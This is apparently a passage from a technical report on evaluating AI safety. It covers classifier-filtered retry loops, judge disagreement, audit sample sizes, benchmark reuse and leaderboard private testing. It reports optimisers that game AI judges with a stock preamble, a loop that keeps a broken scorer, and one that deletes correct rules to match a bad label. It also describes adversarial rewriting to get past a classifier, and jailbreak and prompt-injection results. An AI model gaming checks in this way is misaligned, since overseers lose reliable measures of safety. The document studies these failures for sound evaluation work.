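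This is the best result for a retry loop in the experiments described so far, and the conditions help explain it. The classifier had to detect only one narrow kind of harm, and it was trained on 166,210 labelled examples that included this model's own writing. The story excerpts were ordinary, and nobody tuned the story model to get past the classifier. A story can also continue in many ways, so blocking a quarter of harmless text matters little, whereas a chatbot that has to answer a medical question has fewer alternatives.

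The last row of the table gives the results when people searched for false passes. Contractors rewrote injurious text while watching its score, using software that suggested the word changes that would lower the score most. Random sampling had found two misses in 100,033 continuations, but a contractor with this software found one every 13 minutes. In the published version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues report that adversarial training raised the time needed from 13 to 26 minutes with the software and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It did not measurably change the failure rate on ordinary text. These times show that a classifier can have a very low failure rate on random text and still have false passes that are easy to find by following the score. They don't predict how soon a development loop would find one, because the contractors could write anything, including sentences the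 story model would almost never produce.

Later in 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* described the first announcement of the work as too positive. A researcher had since spent about 40 minutes with the software and written a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass. Redwood Research also suspects that much of the gain from adversarial training came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' rewrites.

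### When safety judges disagree

Human labelling on this scale is expensive, so many researchers check their results with a second classifier instead. That works only if the second classifier is right where the first is wrong, and recent results show that the choice of classifier can reverse a conclusion.

*The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies text diffusion models, which fill in or revise many word positions at once instead of writing one word after another. An existing method, SAD, steers such a model away from examples of unsafe text at every position. The new method, SADDER, steers only at positions where the model's internal activity resembles its activity for harmful responses. A "warm-up" variant uses SAD for the early steps and SADDER afterwards.

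The researchers tested these defences on 100 harmful requests, with three runs each, using two attacks designed for diffusion models. Three classifiers judged the responses. The table shows the share they called harmful for a model named Dream:

| Attack and change in defence | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD: no defence → SADDER with warm-up | 51.7% → 42.7% | 64.0% → 55.0% | 66.0% → 69.0% |
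| DIJA: SAD → SADDER | 80.3% → 72.3% | 42.3% → 57.3% | 96.3% → 97.3% |

Under the PAD attack, the defence appears to reduce harm according to two judges but increase it according to WildGuard. The increase could easily be chance, because WildGuard's 95% intervals overlap heavily, running from 58% to 74% without the defence and from 60% to 77% with it. The disagreement is much clearer under the DIJA attack, where changing from SAD to SADDER lowered the HarmBench classifier's rate by 8 points and raised Llama Guard's by 15. The 95% interval for each change excludes zero.

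The judges disagree partly because they define harm differently. The HarmBench classifier assesses whether a response carries out the specific harmful request, whereas Llama Guard checks for unsafe content and WildGuard for a harmful response. When one rival defence left Dream's text badly garbled, the HarmBench classifier labelled 33% of responses harmful, Llama Guard 84% and WildGuard 98%. A garbled answer may well contain unsafe content without giving usable instructions. A team therefore has to define harm before it can choose a judge.

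The text that a judge receives matters too. The DIJA attack supplies part of the response and has the model fill the gaps. When Yusuf and colleagues removed the attacker's words and judged only what undefended Dream had written, Llama Guard's rate dropped from 81% to 49%, while WildGuard's stayed at 97%. (The DIJA row in the table counts only the model's own words.)

Nobody labelled these responses by hand, so the study doesn't show which judge is most accurate. The disagreement also makes other results based on a single judge less certain, including the rates in Wachi and colleagues' safety-hacking experiment.

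Selecting responses with one classifier can also reduce the share that an independent classifier labels unsafe. Yusuf and colleagues also used best-of-n, picking responses with one classifier and checking them with Llama Guard. On toxic prompts, the share of responses from the diffusion model LLaDA that Llama Guard labeled unsafe fell from 38.6% with one draw to 24.7% with four and 19.0% with eight. On another diffusion model, UDLM, best-of-n brought no improvement even with eight draws, so a team can't assume that gains on one classifier's scores will carry over to another's. Eight draws is also mild selection compared with the hundreds in the experiments where true quality fell.

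### Hosted classifiers that change or close

If a company updates a hosted classifier between two measurements, the old and new scores are no longer comparable.

Comparisons across papers are especially vulnerable to classifier updates. Welbl and colleagues reported that their best combination of methods cut toxicity to a sixth of the best earlier result on toxic prompts and a seventeenth on ordinary prompts. They scored their own text with Perspective but copied the earlier results from a 2020 paper. If Google had updated Perspective in between, part of the improvement could have come from the update, and readers could not tell how much from the published figures alone.

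A team can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it on the day of each measurement. Suppose that 870 of 1,000 stored texts pass in January and 890 pass in June. Because the texts are the same, the rise of 2 percentage points must come from the classifier. If the texts have human labels, the team can also see whether the classifier update fixed false blocks or introduced new false passes. To compare two chatbot versions, it is safer to store the responses of both and score them all on the same day than to subtract 2 points from the new version's pass rate, because the classifier update may affect the chatbot's responses differently from the stored texts.

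That remedy fails when the service shuts down. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, and its makers will not offer direct support for moving to another service. After that, nobody will be able to score a new system with the classifier used in a large body of published work on toxicity. Researchers can score both old and new systems with a different classifier only if they kept the generated text. A team using an open-weight guard model such as Llama Guard can avoid the problem by storing a copy.

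### How many responses to label

To measure harm among passed responses, a team can take a random sample from the log of what users actually received, after any retries, and have people label it. The size of the sample limits what a clean result can prove. If the true rate of harm is q, the chance of finding no harm in 300 responses is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when q is 1.0%, so a clean audit of 300 responses still allows a rate of about 1% at 95% confidence. The same calculation gives these upper limits for other results:

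| Harmful responses found | In 300 labelled | In 3,000 labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

If an audit finds no harmful responses, the upper confidence limit on the harm rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of labels. A team would need to label about 100,000 responses and find none harmful to show that the rate is below 0.003%, the level Ziegler and colleagues estimated.

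When most harmful responses are in an identifiable group, the team can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. In the earlier example with easy and hard prompts and a budget of 20 tries, 89% of accepted responses passed on the first try, and only 0.65% of those are harmful. The other 11% needed at least one retry, and 34% of those are harmful. A random sample of 300 would contain only about 34 retried responses.

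Suppose the team instead labels 150 responses from each group, and finds 1 harmful response among those that passed at once and 51 among the retried ones. It then weights each group by its share of all accepted responses:

0.887 × 1/150 + 0.113 × 51/150 = 4.4%.

Without the weights, the figure would be 52 out of 300, or 17%, which is far too high. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 0.7 points, compared with 1.2 for a simple random sample. The team would need about 800 labels to get the same precision from random sampling.

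Besides dividing the log by attempt number, a team can sample more heavily from sensitive topics, languages in which the classifier is weak, or scores just inside the threshold. Every accepted response must still have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a group that nobody sampled. Even first-attempt responses with excellent scores, which seem least worth checking, could include false passes.

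If the labelled responses come from single draws rather than the finished loop, they need a different correction. Ziegler and colleagues had labels for one continuation per story excerpt. Hard excerpts rarely produced an accepted continuation, so they were rare among the accepted ones. A loop that keeps trying would answer almost all of them. The researchers therefore drew 100 more continuations per excerpt, recorded the share that passed, and weighted each accepted continuation by 1 divided by that share. This needs more computing but no more labels. In the example with easy and hard prompts, weighting raises the harm rate among accepted single draws from 0.65% to 5.0%, the correct figure for unlimited retries.

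### Labels from outside the loop

The labels must not have been used in tuning, because the system may then already fit those particular responses or the labellers' mistakes. For the same reason, a team that changes its chatbot in response to an audit needs a new sample to test whether the change worked.

Labellers should not know the classifier's score or which version of the chatbot wrote a response. They also need a written definition of harm. Even then they will make mistakes, which matter more when harm is rare. Suppose that 0.1% of 10,000 passed responses are harmful and that labellers wrongly call 0.4% of the harmless ones harmful. They would report about 40 false alarms along with the 10 real cases. In Redwood's large test, two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of continuations, more than 100 times the failure rate the researchers were trying to measure, and a more trusted person decided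 those cases. Toxicity is harder to agree on, and Welbl and colleagues' raters had an agreement of 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A second reading of every response labelled harmful removes most false alarms. It doesn't catch harm that the first labeller missed, so a team should also have someone reread a random sample of the responses labelled harmless.

### Choosing a retry budget from an audit

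Teams may also want to know how harm changes with the number of draws, to choose a safe setting. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, study this for best-of-n, using correct answers to exam-style questions in place of safe responses. The n that looks best on a measured curve may look best partly by chance, so the margin of error has to hold for every n at once. For 100 questions and every n up to 64, a standard method needs 192,000 generated answers to guarantee a margin of about 3 points, while their method needed 79,133.

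The saving depends on asking the same questions in every round. At n = 64, about three quarters of the variation in results came from differences between questions, and covering the whole list each round removes that part. But the guarantee then applies only to the questions on the list. A team that wants to estimate harm in future traffic has to keep drawing fresh prompts, which takes more work.

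Human labels are usually the scarcer resource in a safety audit, and Sarkar and Baichoo show how to use fewer of them. As the system draws responses one by one, the response it would return changes only when a new one sets a record score. If no two scores tie, the kth response has a 1 in k chance of setting a record, and these chances add up to 4.7 over 64 draws. A person can therefore trace the harm for every n from 1 to 64 by labeling only the record-setting responses, about five per prompt on average.

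The audit still has to generate many responses because, as in safety hacking, a rare response can determine the outcome when n is large.

### Correcting automatic labels

A few hundred trusted labels can also correct a much larger number of automatic ones. The team runs a second judge on all passed responses and has people label a random sample of them. It then computes

estimated harm = judge's rate on all responses + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample).

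The term in brackets estimates the judge's average error. If the sample is random, the corrected estimate is right on average, however poor the judge is. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and in machine learning it is the simplest form of *prediction-powered inference*.

Suppose the second judge flags 5.5% of 20,000 passed responses. People label 500 of the 20,000 and find 22 harmful. The judge flagged 20 of those 22 and also 4 harmless ones, so its rate on the sample is 0.4 points too high. Subtracting this from 5.5% gives a corrected estimate of 5.1%, with a standard error of 0.5 points. The human labels alone give 4.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Without the judge, the team would need about 1,600 human labels to reach the same precision.

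The benefit depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. In this example they disagree on 1.2% of responses, while about 4% are harmful. If the judge's mistakes are more common than harmful responses, the correction adds more noise than it removes. This easily happens when harm is rare. If 0.1% of responses are harmful, a judge that disagrees with people on 1% would make the estimate about three times less precise. The team can limit this loss of precision by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a factor between 0 and 1 in both places where they appear in the formula. The best factor for a poor judge is close to 0, which leaves the human estimate almost unchanged.

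The classifier inside the loop can't be this second judge because it labeled every response in the log "safe", which reduces the formula to the human rate. Its scores may still help if harmful responses tend to pass by a narrow margin.

A team can also use the second judge's flags to choose which responses to label. In the example, the judge flagged 1,100 of the 20,000 passed responses, and the team could label 250 of those and 250 of the other 18,900. Any harmful responses that both classifiers missed are in the unflagged group, and only human labeling can reveal them. If people find nothing harmful in the unflagged sample, up to 1.2% of that group, or about 225 responses, could still be harmful.

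## Records of reused tests in contests and leaderboards

Thousands of people have competed for years on the same few test sets. Researchers who checked the scores found that reuse had usually inflated them very little, even though tuning against one test set can in theory inflate a team's score badly.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which examples belong to which part. They see only their public score until the contest ends, when the private scores decide the winner. If contestants have overfitted to the public examples, their public scores should be higher than their private ones. Blum and Hardt mention numerous complaints on Kaggle's forums that this happens.

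Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. These are the four with the most submissions:

| Contest | Submissions | Public test examples | Public scores of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
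| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | close to private scores |
| Insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | about 1 point too high |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | about 1 point too low |
| Product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | close to private scores |

In the insurance contest, an entry's two scores would typically differ by about 0.2 points by chance alone, so the 1-point gap probably includes some real overfitting. The speech contest had far fewer public examples, and its error was in the opposite direction. For that many submissions, the union bound allows an error of 4.7 points for a fixed list, and the bound for fully adaptive submissions is more than 100 points.

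The researchers also calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as each entry's. Large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top 10% of entries and least common among teams' first entries, as overfitting would produce. But in contests this large, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. Many contestants also use the same software, so chance affects their entries in similar ways.

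In most of the 34 contests, the average gap was under 2 points and favoured the private score about as often as the public one. Five contests had larger gaps. One had a split that was not properly random, one drew all its data from seven people, and the other three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues do not count these as overfitting, but many safety tests resemble these five more than the four in the table. A few hundred prompts written from a dozen templates give an unreliable pass rate even if nobody tunes against them.

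Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples as protection. In the earlier example of 100 equally good chatbot versions with a true pass rate of 95%, the winner's measured rate was 1.7 points too high on 1,000 prompts. It would be about 0.5 points too high on 10,000. An error of 1.7 points would matter little in most contests, but here it makes the failure rate look like 3.3% instead of 5%, which is about a third too low.

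More recent contests look similar. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though with considerable variance.

### A rebuilt ImageNet test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, after almost ten years of heavy use. They took new images from the original sources, had people label them under the original instructions, and ran existing models on them. Every model did worse:

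| Benchmark and model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |

Years of overfitting do not seem to explain these drops, because later models' lead over earlier ones grew on the new images. Researchers built the later models after many more rounds of tuning on the old test, so overfitting should have shrunk that lead. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

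Recht and colleagues think the new images are slightly harder than the originals. For ImageNet, they recorded what share of workers had picked each image as an example of its class. When they chose new images whose shares matched those in the original test, average accuracy was 12 points lower than on the original. When they chose the images that workers had picked most often, it was 2 points higher. All the images had correct labels, so a detail of the selection method changed accuracy by 14 points.

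The paper also gives a simple model in which each image has a difficulty, drawn from a bell curve, and each classifier has a skill. If every new image is harder by the same amount, all classifiers move the same distance along a bell curve, which lowers accuracy by fewer points near 100% than near 50%. On CIFAR-10, the model predicts from the random-features classifier's drop that the best classifier should fall to 95.5%, which it did. On ImageNet, it predicts from AlexNet's drop that the best classifier should score just under 74%, and it scored 72.2%.

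By this calculation, a harder test would increase the later models' lead anyway, so the larger lead is weaker evidence against overfitting than it appears. The shortfall of about 1.5 points on ImageNet could come from slightly more overfitting in the best model, sampling error, or a different spread of difficulty. Recht and colleagues also say they cannot rule out overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

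A safety team that writes fresh prompts faces the same ambiguity, because a lower pass rate could mean either overfitting or harder prompts. The team can separate the two by also testing a version from before tuning began. Suppose this early version passes 80% of the old prompts and 72% of the new ones, and the tuned version passes 97% of the old ones. If the new prompts are simply harder, the tuned version should pass about 95% of them. A result of 88% would point to overfitting. It would be better to do what Kaggle does and split one pool of prompts at random before tuning, so that both halves are equally hard apart from chance.

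### Why reuse did so little damage

Mania, Miller and colleagues offer a quantitative explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. They define the similarity of two models as the share of examples on which both are right or both are wrong. The average similarity among 66 ImageNet models was 0.85, compared with the 0.62 expected if the models had made their mistakes independently.

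Two models with a similarity of 0.85 match on 85% of images, so any difference in their measured accuracy comes from the other 15%. If one model's score is accurate, the other's is therefore unlikely to be far off. The union bound ignores this overlap, so it overstates the risk of inaccurate scores.

For ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the ordinary union bound guarantees with 95% probability that 257,397 models chosen in advance would all have measured accuracies within 1 percentage point of their true accuracies. Taking into account the observed similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million if we also assume that some images are easy for every model and that the models make independent mistakes on the rest. The 66 real models fit this assumption only roughly. All of them were right on 28% of the images, and all were wrong on 5%.

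If an analyst chooses each model based on the exact scores of earlier ones, and each model has 50,001 possible scores, the number of models the analyst might test passes 100 million by the third round. People who act only on improvements use much less information. If an analyst learns only whether each model beat the best so far, the number of possible models doubles with each round, so 100 million covers 26 rounds, compared with 17 under the ordinary bound.

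Recht and colleagues also suggest that researchers behave this way without planning to, which would make the field a rough version of the Ladder. Another possible reason they mention is that researchers test only models that standard training methods produce, so few that could overfit badly reach the test. Their data did not favour either explanation.

Similarity between versions of a chatbot probably protects safety teams too, because small edits to its instructions leave most verdicts unchanged. If two versions get the same verdict on 98% of 1,000 prompts, the chance error in the difference between their pass rates has a standard deviation of at most 0.45 points. For two unrelated versions that each pass 95% of the time, it is about 1 point. The protection is weaker if the team replaces the underlying model, or if responses vary a lot from run to run, because even the same instructions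 can then get different verdicts on the same prompt.

Automated search does not necessarily remove the protection that comes from models making similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues ran a program to search for good network designs on CIFAR-10. Its 20 highest-scoring designs had an average similarity of 97.6%, compared with about 94% for independent mistakes at the same accuracy. The bound that accounts for similarity allowed 12 times as many models to be tested as the ordinary bound. Bertran and colleagues' work is consistent with this, since their research agents did not overfit noticeably even when they saw full scores. Neither experiment involved an agent that ran thousands of trials against a small safety test.

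### True labels and fallible judges

These contests and benchmarks scored each answer against a label, so apart from labelling mistakes, a wrong answer could not earn credit by being well worded. In the earlier formula, P − S = (P − Q) + (Q − S), the term Q − S was therefore close to zero, and the small gaps that researchers found are evidence only about P − Q.

If Kaggle ran a safety contest with a guard model as the judge, false passes would raise a chatbot's public and private scores equally, so Roelofs and colleagues' comparison of the two would not detect the problem. The contest record is good evidence that moderate reuse of a large test set does little damage, but it could not have revealed classifier exploitation.

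Safety teams that read blocked responses also get more detailed feedback than Kaggle contestants, who saw only a total score. The ImageNet results are somewhat reassuring, because overfitting was small even though most researchers developed their models on the same labelled images they used for testing and could have studied every mistake. But those researchers were choosing among models trained on separate images, not writing rules aimed at single test examples.

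### Choosing among private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. On the usual scale for such scores, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies had privately tested many variants and published only one. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate vision leaderboard. According to the paper's conference abstract, one provider tested 27 variants and published a model that ranked second. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

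"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes an experiment on Chatbot Arena to see how much a developer could gain by submitting several models and keeping the best score. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap. They do, and chance easily explains the 17-point difference between their scores. But a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that chance. If 27 equally good variants had margins of error as wide as those of the identical copies, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

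The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues' paper describes the result of its simulation as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It adds that the bias fades as new votes arrive after release. If old and new votes count equally, another 3,000 votes would halve the bias. Discarding the votes from before the release would remove it at once.

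LMArena also says that any company may test as many variants as capacity allows, under a policy it has published since March 2024. If a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues want stricter rules that would ban withdrawing scores and limit companies to perhaps three variants at a time. The blogger Simon Willison criticised the operators' first replies for not addressing the main complaint, that companies can publish only their best result.

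New votes correct the part of a score that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from pleasing voters without giving better answers, because new voters have similar tastes. Private testing does help companies find better models, as LMArena says, but "better" here means more popular with Arena's voters. In this respect the leaderboard is closer to a safety classifier than to ImageNet.

A second experiment shows how narrow such gains can be. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts with GPT-4o as the judge:

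| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena replies that a fixed test with an AI judge does not represent Chatbot Arena, so the doubled win rate should not be used to predict leaderboard scores. The result does show that training on similar prompts can greatly raise one score without raising another, but it cannot separate gains from real skill at such prompts from gains due to a style that GPT-4o rates highly.

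Some new prompts on the leaderboard also repeat earlier ones. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Language-model developers can also train on test material by accident. *soft contamination*, which studied the open-data model Olmo 3, found that training data for modern language models includes text that amounts to samples from major reasoning benchmarks. This can inflate a test score even if nobody has used that score to choose between versions of a model.

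### Hidden prompts and evaluators in AILuminate

Organisers of safety tests try to prevent both kinds of exposure. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, tests whether chatbots resist prompts designed to elicit harmful responses in 12 hazard categories. It launched with 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 confidential official ones, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). Suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* says the organisers then split them into the two sets, partly to prevent overfitting.

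MLCommons' LLM safety benchmark uses a group of language models trained to judge responses as its evaluator. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that no model in the first round was exposed to the prompts in advance or had access to the evaluator. MLCommons now offers developers two practice tests. The offline test is for repeated tuning and uses the practice prompts and an open-source evaluator. The online test uses the private evaluator and, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a random sample of roughly half the full benchmark prompt set. Developers may use the results internally but may not publish them under the MLCommons name.

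If that half comes from the official prompts, as the wording suggests, practice could cause slight overfitting. If a developer tried 100 versions on 6,000 prompts and each version truly passed 95% of the time, the highest-scoring version's practice score would be about 0.7 percentage points too high. Half of the official prompts would still be new, so its official score would be about 0.35 points too high.

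Access to the private evaluator's verdicts is a bigger concern. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best will also keep any false passes that raise the score, and these will carry over to the official prompts. Practising offline carries a similar risk if the open-source evaluator makes some of the same mistakes as the private one. Limiting practice runs would leave fewer chances for overfitting and exploitation, but it would not correct the evaluator's mistakes.

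Hidden prompts also need replacing, since a company that runs a test on its own servers can record them. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) describes measuring each prompt's quality to detect stale ones and keeping reserves to replace them. Google DeepMind (2026) is working with MLCommons and others to test a Gemini model on confidential benchmarks in an environment designed to keep the prompts private. As with ImageNet, replacement prompts may be harder or easier than the old ones, so organisers need to run some older systems on both sets before comparing grades across years. A grade also applies only to the exact system tested. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* counts a system as different after any change that affects the overall workflow.

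Human ratings are the part of AILuminate that can detect classifier exploitation. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) says that people rate a small percentage of responses to verify the evaluator's accuracy, and it lists evaluator uncertainty among the benchmark's limitations. If people rated 240 of the responses to 12,000 prompts (2%) and found no false passes, up to about 1.2% of all the responses could still be false passes. The rated sample also has to include responses from the system under test, because its developer's tuning may have produced false passes that are absent from other systems' responses.

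## Reports from development loops graded by an AI judge

A company can run the whole development loop itself, whereas on a leaderboard an outside organiser holds the test and decides who sees the scores. In such a loop, one language model rewrites a system's prompt, an AI judge grades the results, and a program keeps the new prompt if the grade rises. The loop can go through many versions before a person reads any of the answers.

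### Automatic tuning on contracts and code

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt tuning in commercial use. Nine of the ten test suites covered contracts and company policies, and the tenth covered code quality. In the policy suites, the system had to decide whether a contract clause broke a rule, quote the offending words and explain the problem. An AI judge checked whether the explanation matched a human reviewer's.

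The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser, the language model that rewrites the prompt, made the system open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at finding defects. The preamble would raise the pass rate just as much on new contracts, so a larger test would not have exposed the problem.

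Wahi may go too far in attributing the whole gain to wording. The same judge had failed a correct explanation because it lacked a stock phrase, so the preamble may have helped some good explanations pass that would otherwise have failed. Precision at finding defects measures a different skill, so it can't show whether this happened. Somebody would have to read the explanations from before and after the change.

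The paper gives no case counts or precision figures for this episode. None of its suites is the right size to produce 23.1%, so that figure must come from part of a suite or several combined. It could be 3 cases out of 13. If the numbers are that small, a moderate change in precision could easily go unnoticed.

Another loop tuned the judge itself. The judge scored directories of code from 1 to 5, and the optimiser rewrote its instructions to bring the scores closer to reference scores. On a subset of 15 directories, the tuned judge matched the engineers' scores exactly 80% of the time. On all 54 directories, the same prompt matched 51.9%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the size of the subset as 10.)

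Overfitting probably explains part of this drop, but the labels changed too. The 80% measures agreement with people. The 51.9% mostly measures agreement with another model, which was tuned to imitate the engineers and scored 39 of the 54 directories. The engineers scored the other 15.

Rewriting the judge's rubric did not help. The judge matched the reference on 25 of the 54 directories with the original rubric, and on 23 to 25 with each of four successive rewrites. Wahi then left the rubric alone and required the judge to write its reasons before its score, and the judge matched on 28. The gain over the original is only three directories and comes from single runs, so it is weak evidence for the new order. The test was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from a better rubric.

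Labelled examples may work better than rewritten rules. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes adding examples from 20 human-scored samples to a judge's prompt. On 10 other samples, the judge's average alignment with human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

Wahi's largest suite gives evidence against overfitting. The optimiser could see 81 of the suite's 100 cases. After tuning, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points (nine cases) on those 81 and by 10.5 points (two cases) on the 19 held-out cases. If two held-out cases went from failing to passing and none went the other way, an exact test gives p = 0.5, so the result fits a real gain but does not establish one. Because an AI judge scored both groups, even a much larger holdout would show only that the judge's approval extended to new cases.

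The optimiser also benefited from faults outside the judge. In one early run, it replaced a scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the scoring program could no longer read the judge's output. The program silently entered 3 for every score. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the broken prompt. In another case, a data-loading bug had labelled a contract as acceptable even though it had missing tax clauses. The system had correctly flagged the omission, so the optimiser deleted the system's tax rules to match the wrong label.

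This is one author's field report on one family of models, with suites of 9 to 100 cases. Outsiders cannot reproduce the figures because the systems run on internal infrastructure. The report is good evidence that these failures occur in ordinary commercial work, but it cannot show how common they are.

### One classifier as filter and yardstick

In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) automated the choice of safety settings around a small chatbot, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Four safety instructions could each be on or off, and the filter had three modes, which made 48 combinations. The filter was a classifier that read the prompt and response together and estimated the probability of harm. If that probability reached a threshold, the system sent a fixed refusal instead of the response.

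The same classifier then measured the result by judging the final responses to 50 requests for malware, 50 *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training) and 50 harmless prompts. Abdulkadir acknowledges that any blind spot in the classifier affects both the filter and the measurements.

The published results suggest that this circularity badly distorted them. In "mild" mode, the filter substituted a fixed refusal for every response whose estimated probability of being harmful was at least 0.5. The paper does not state the cutoff used to measure jailbreak success, but the natural choice is the same 0.5. With that cutoff, no response that passed the filter could count as harmful, so the classifier could only have flagged the fixed refusals. Yet the reported jailbreak success rate in mild mode was 88% or 90% with every combination of instructions.

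That is plausible, because a jailbreak prompt looks alarming whatever follows it. It would also explain why changing the instructions hardly affected the rate, since the refusal text was always the same. The filter may have blocked most of the jailbreaks and had those blocks counted as failures, while any false passes counted as successes. Abdulkadir concludes instead that simple instructions and a general classifier do not stop jailbreaks.

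The measurement on harmless prompts has the opposite fault. The classifier flagged 42% of the responses to these prompts without a filter and 22% with the filter in mild mode. But the filter lowered the rate by refusing to answer, probably on about 20 of the 50 prompts. Whenever the classifier did not flag a refusal, leaving a harmless question unanswered counted as an improvement.

The "strict" mode was the looser of the two, because it replaced a response only at a probability of 0.8 or more. The paper highlights a fall in malware success from 48% to 38% when strict filtering was added to the bare chatbot. Among the 15 combinations of instructions with results for both modes, strict filtering lowered that rate in seven, raised it in four and left it unchanged in four.

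Abdulkadir then used Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, to search for the best combination. It tried 24 configurations on only 10 prompts of each kind. The classifier's three measurements made up 90% of the score Optuna minimised, and response time made up the rest. Optuna found settings about as good as the best from the full test of all 48, in roughly an eighth of the time. This shows that a search can quickly find settings that score well on a classifier, even if the classifier is wrong.

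An independent judge would have had to count refusals of attacks as safe and refusals of harmless questions as failures, and then find fewer harmful responses with the chosen settings than without them, on prompts not used in the search. Human readers could have started by checking the 50 final responses to jailbreaks from a single configuration to see whether the 90% consisted of refusals.

### A safety prompt that evolves behind gates

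In *Enmo Safety*, Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026) put several checks between the optimiser and the finished prompt. Their harness is a layer of text and code around a chatbot. It screens requests with keyword patterns, adds safety guidance, replaces some risky replies, and marks outside documents as data rather than instructions, a technique called *spotlighting*.

In each round, a language model read some of the chatbot's failures and proposed one change. The program used fixed rules to reject proposals that were too long or contained phrases such as "always comply", then tested the rest on a development set. It accepted a change only if the change reduced unsafe replies or needless refusals, did not raise the rate of unsafe replies, and raised the rate of needless refusals by no more than 2 percentage points. An AI judge, always a different model from the one under test, labelled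 the replies.

Of 11 distinct proposals in the first series, the fixed rules stopped five and the development test stopped four, two of which would have raised measured harm. Both accepted changes told the chatbot to refuse less. The second, which produced version 8, began with the words "For benchmark tool-use tasks". The optimiser was given only failures on benchmarks, so it wrote a rule about benchmarks, and the development test could not reveal this flaw because it used the same benchmarks.

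The researchers tuned version 8 on Claude Haiku 4.5. On separate test prompts, it stopped all prompt injections against that model, which had succeeded 8.0% of the time, but harmful requests now succeeded 2.7% of the time instead of never. On GPT-5.3-Codex, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 1.3% to 10.7%. The researchers then wrote a new starting version by hand, tested each change on both models, and arrived at version 12. The table gives the share of all attack prompts that led to an unsafe reply:

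| Test and model | No harness | Spotlighting only | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | – | 1.8% (version 8) |
| First test, GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.0% | – | 13.3% (version 8) |
| New prompts, Haiku 4.5 | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% (version 12) |
| New prompts, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.5% | 2.7% | 5.4% (version 12) |
| Untouched holdout, Haiku 4.5 | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% (version 12) |
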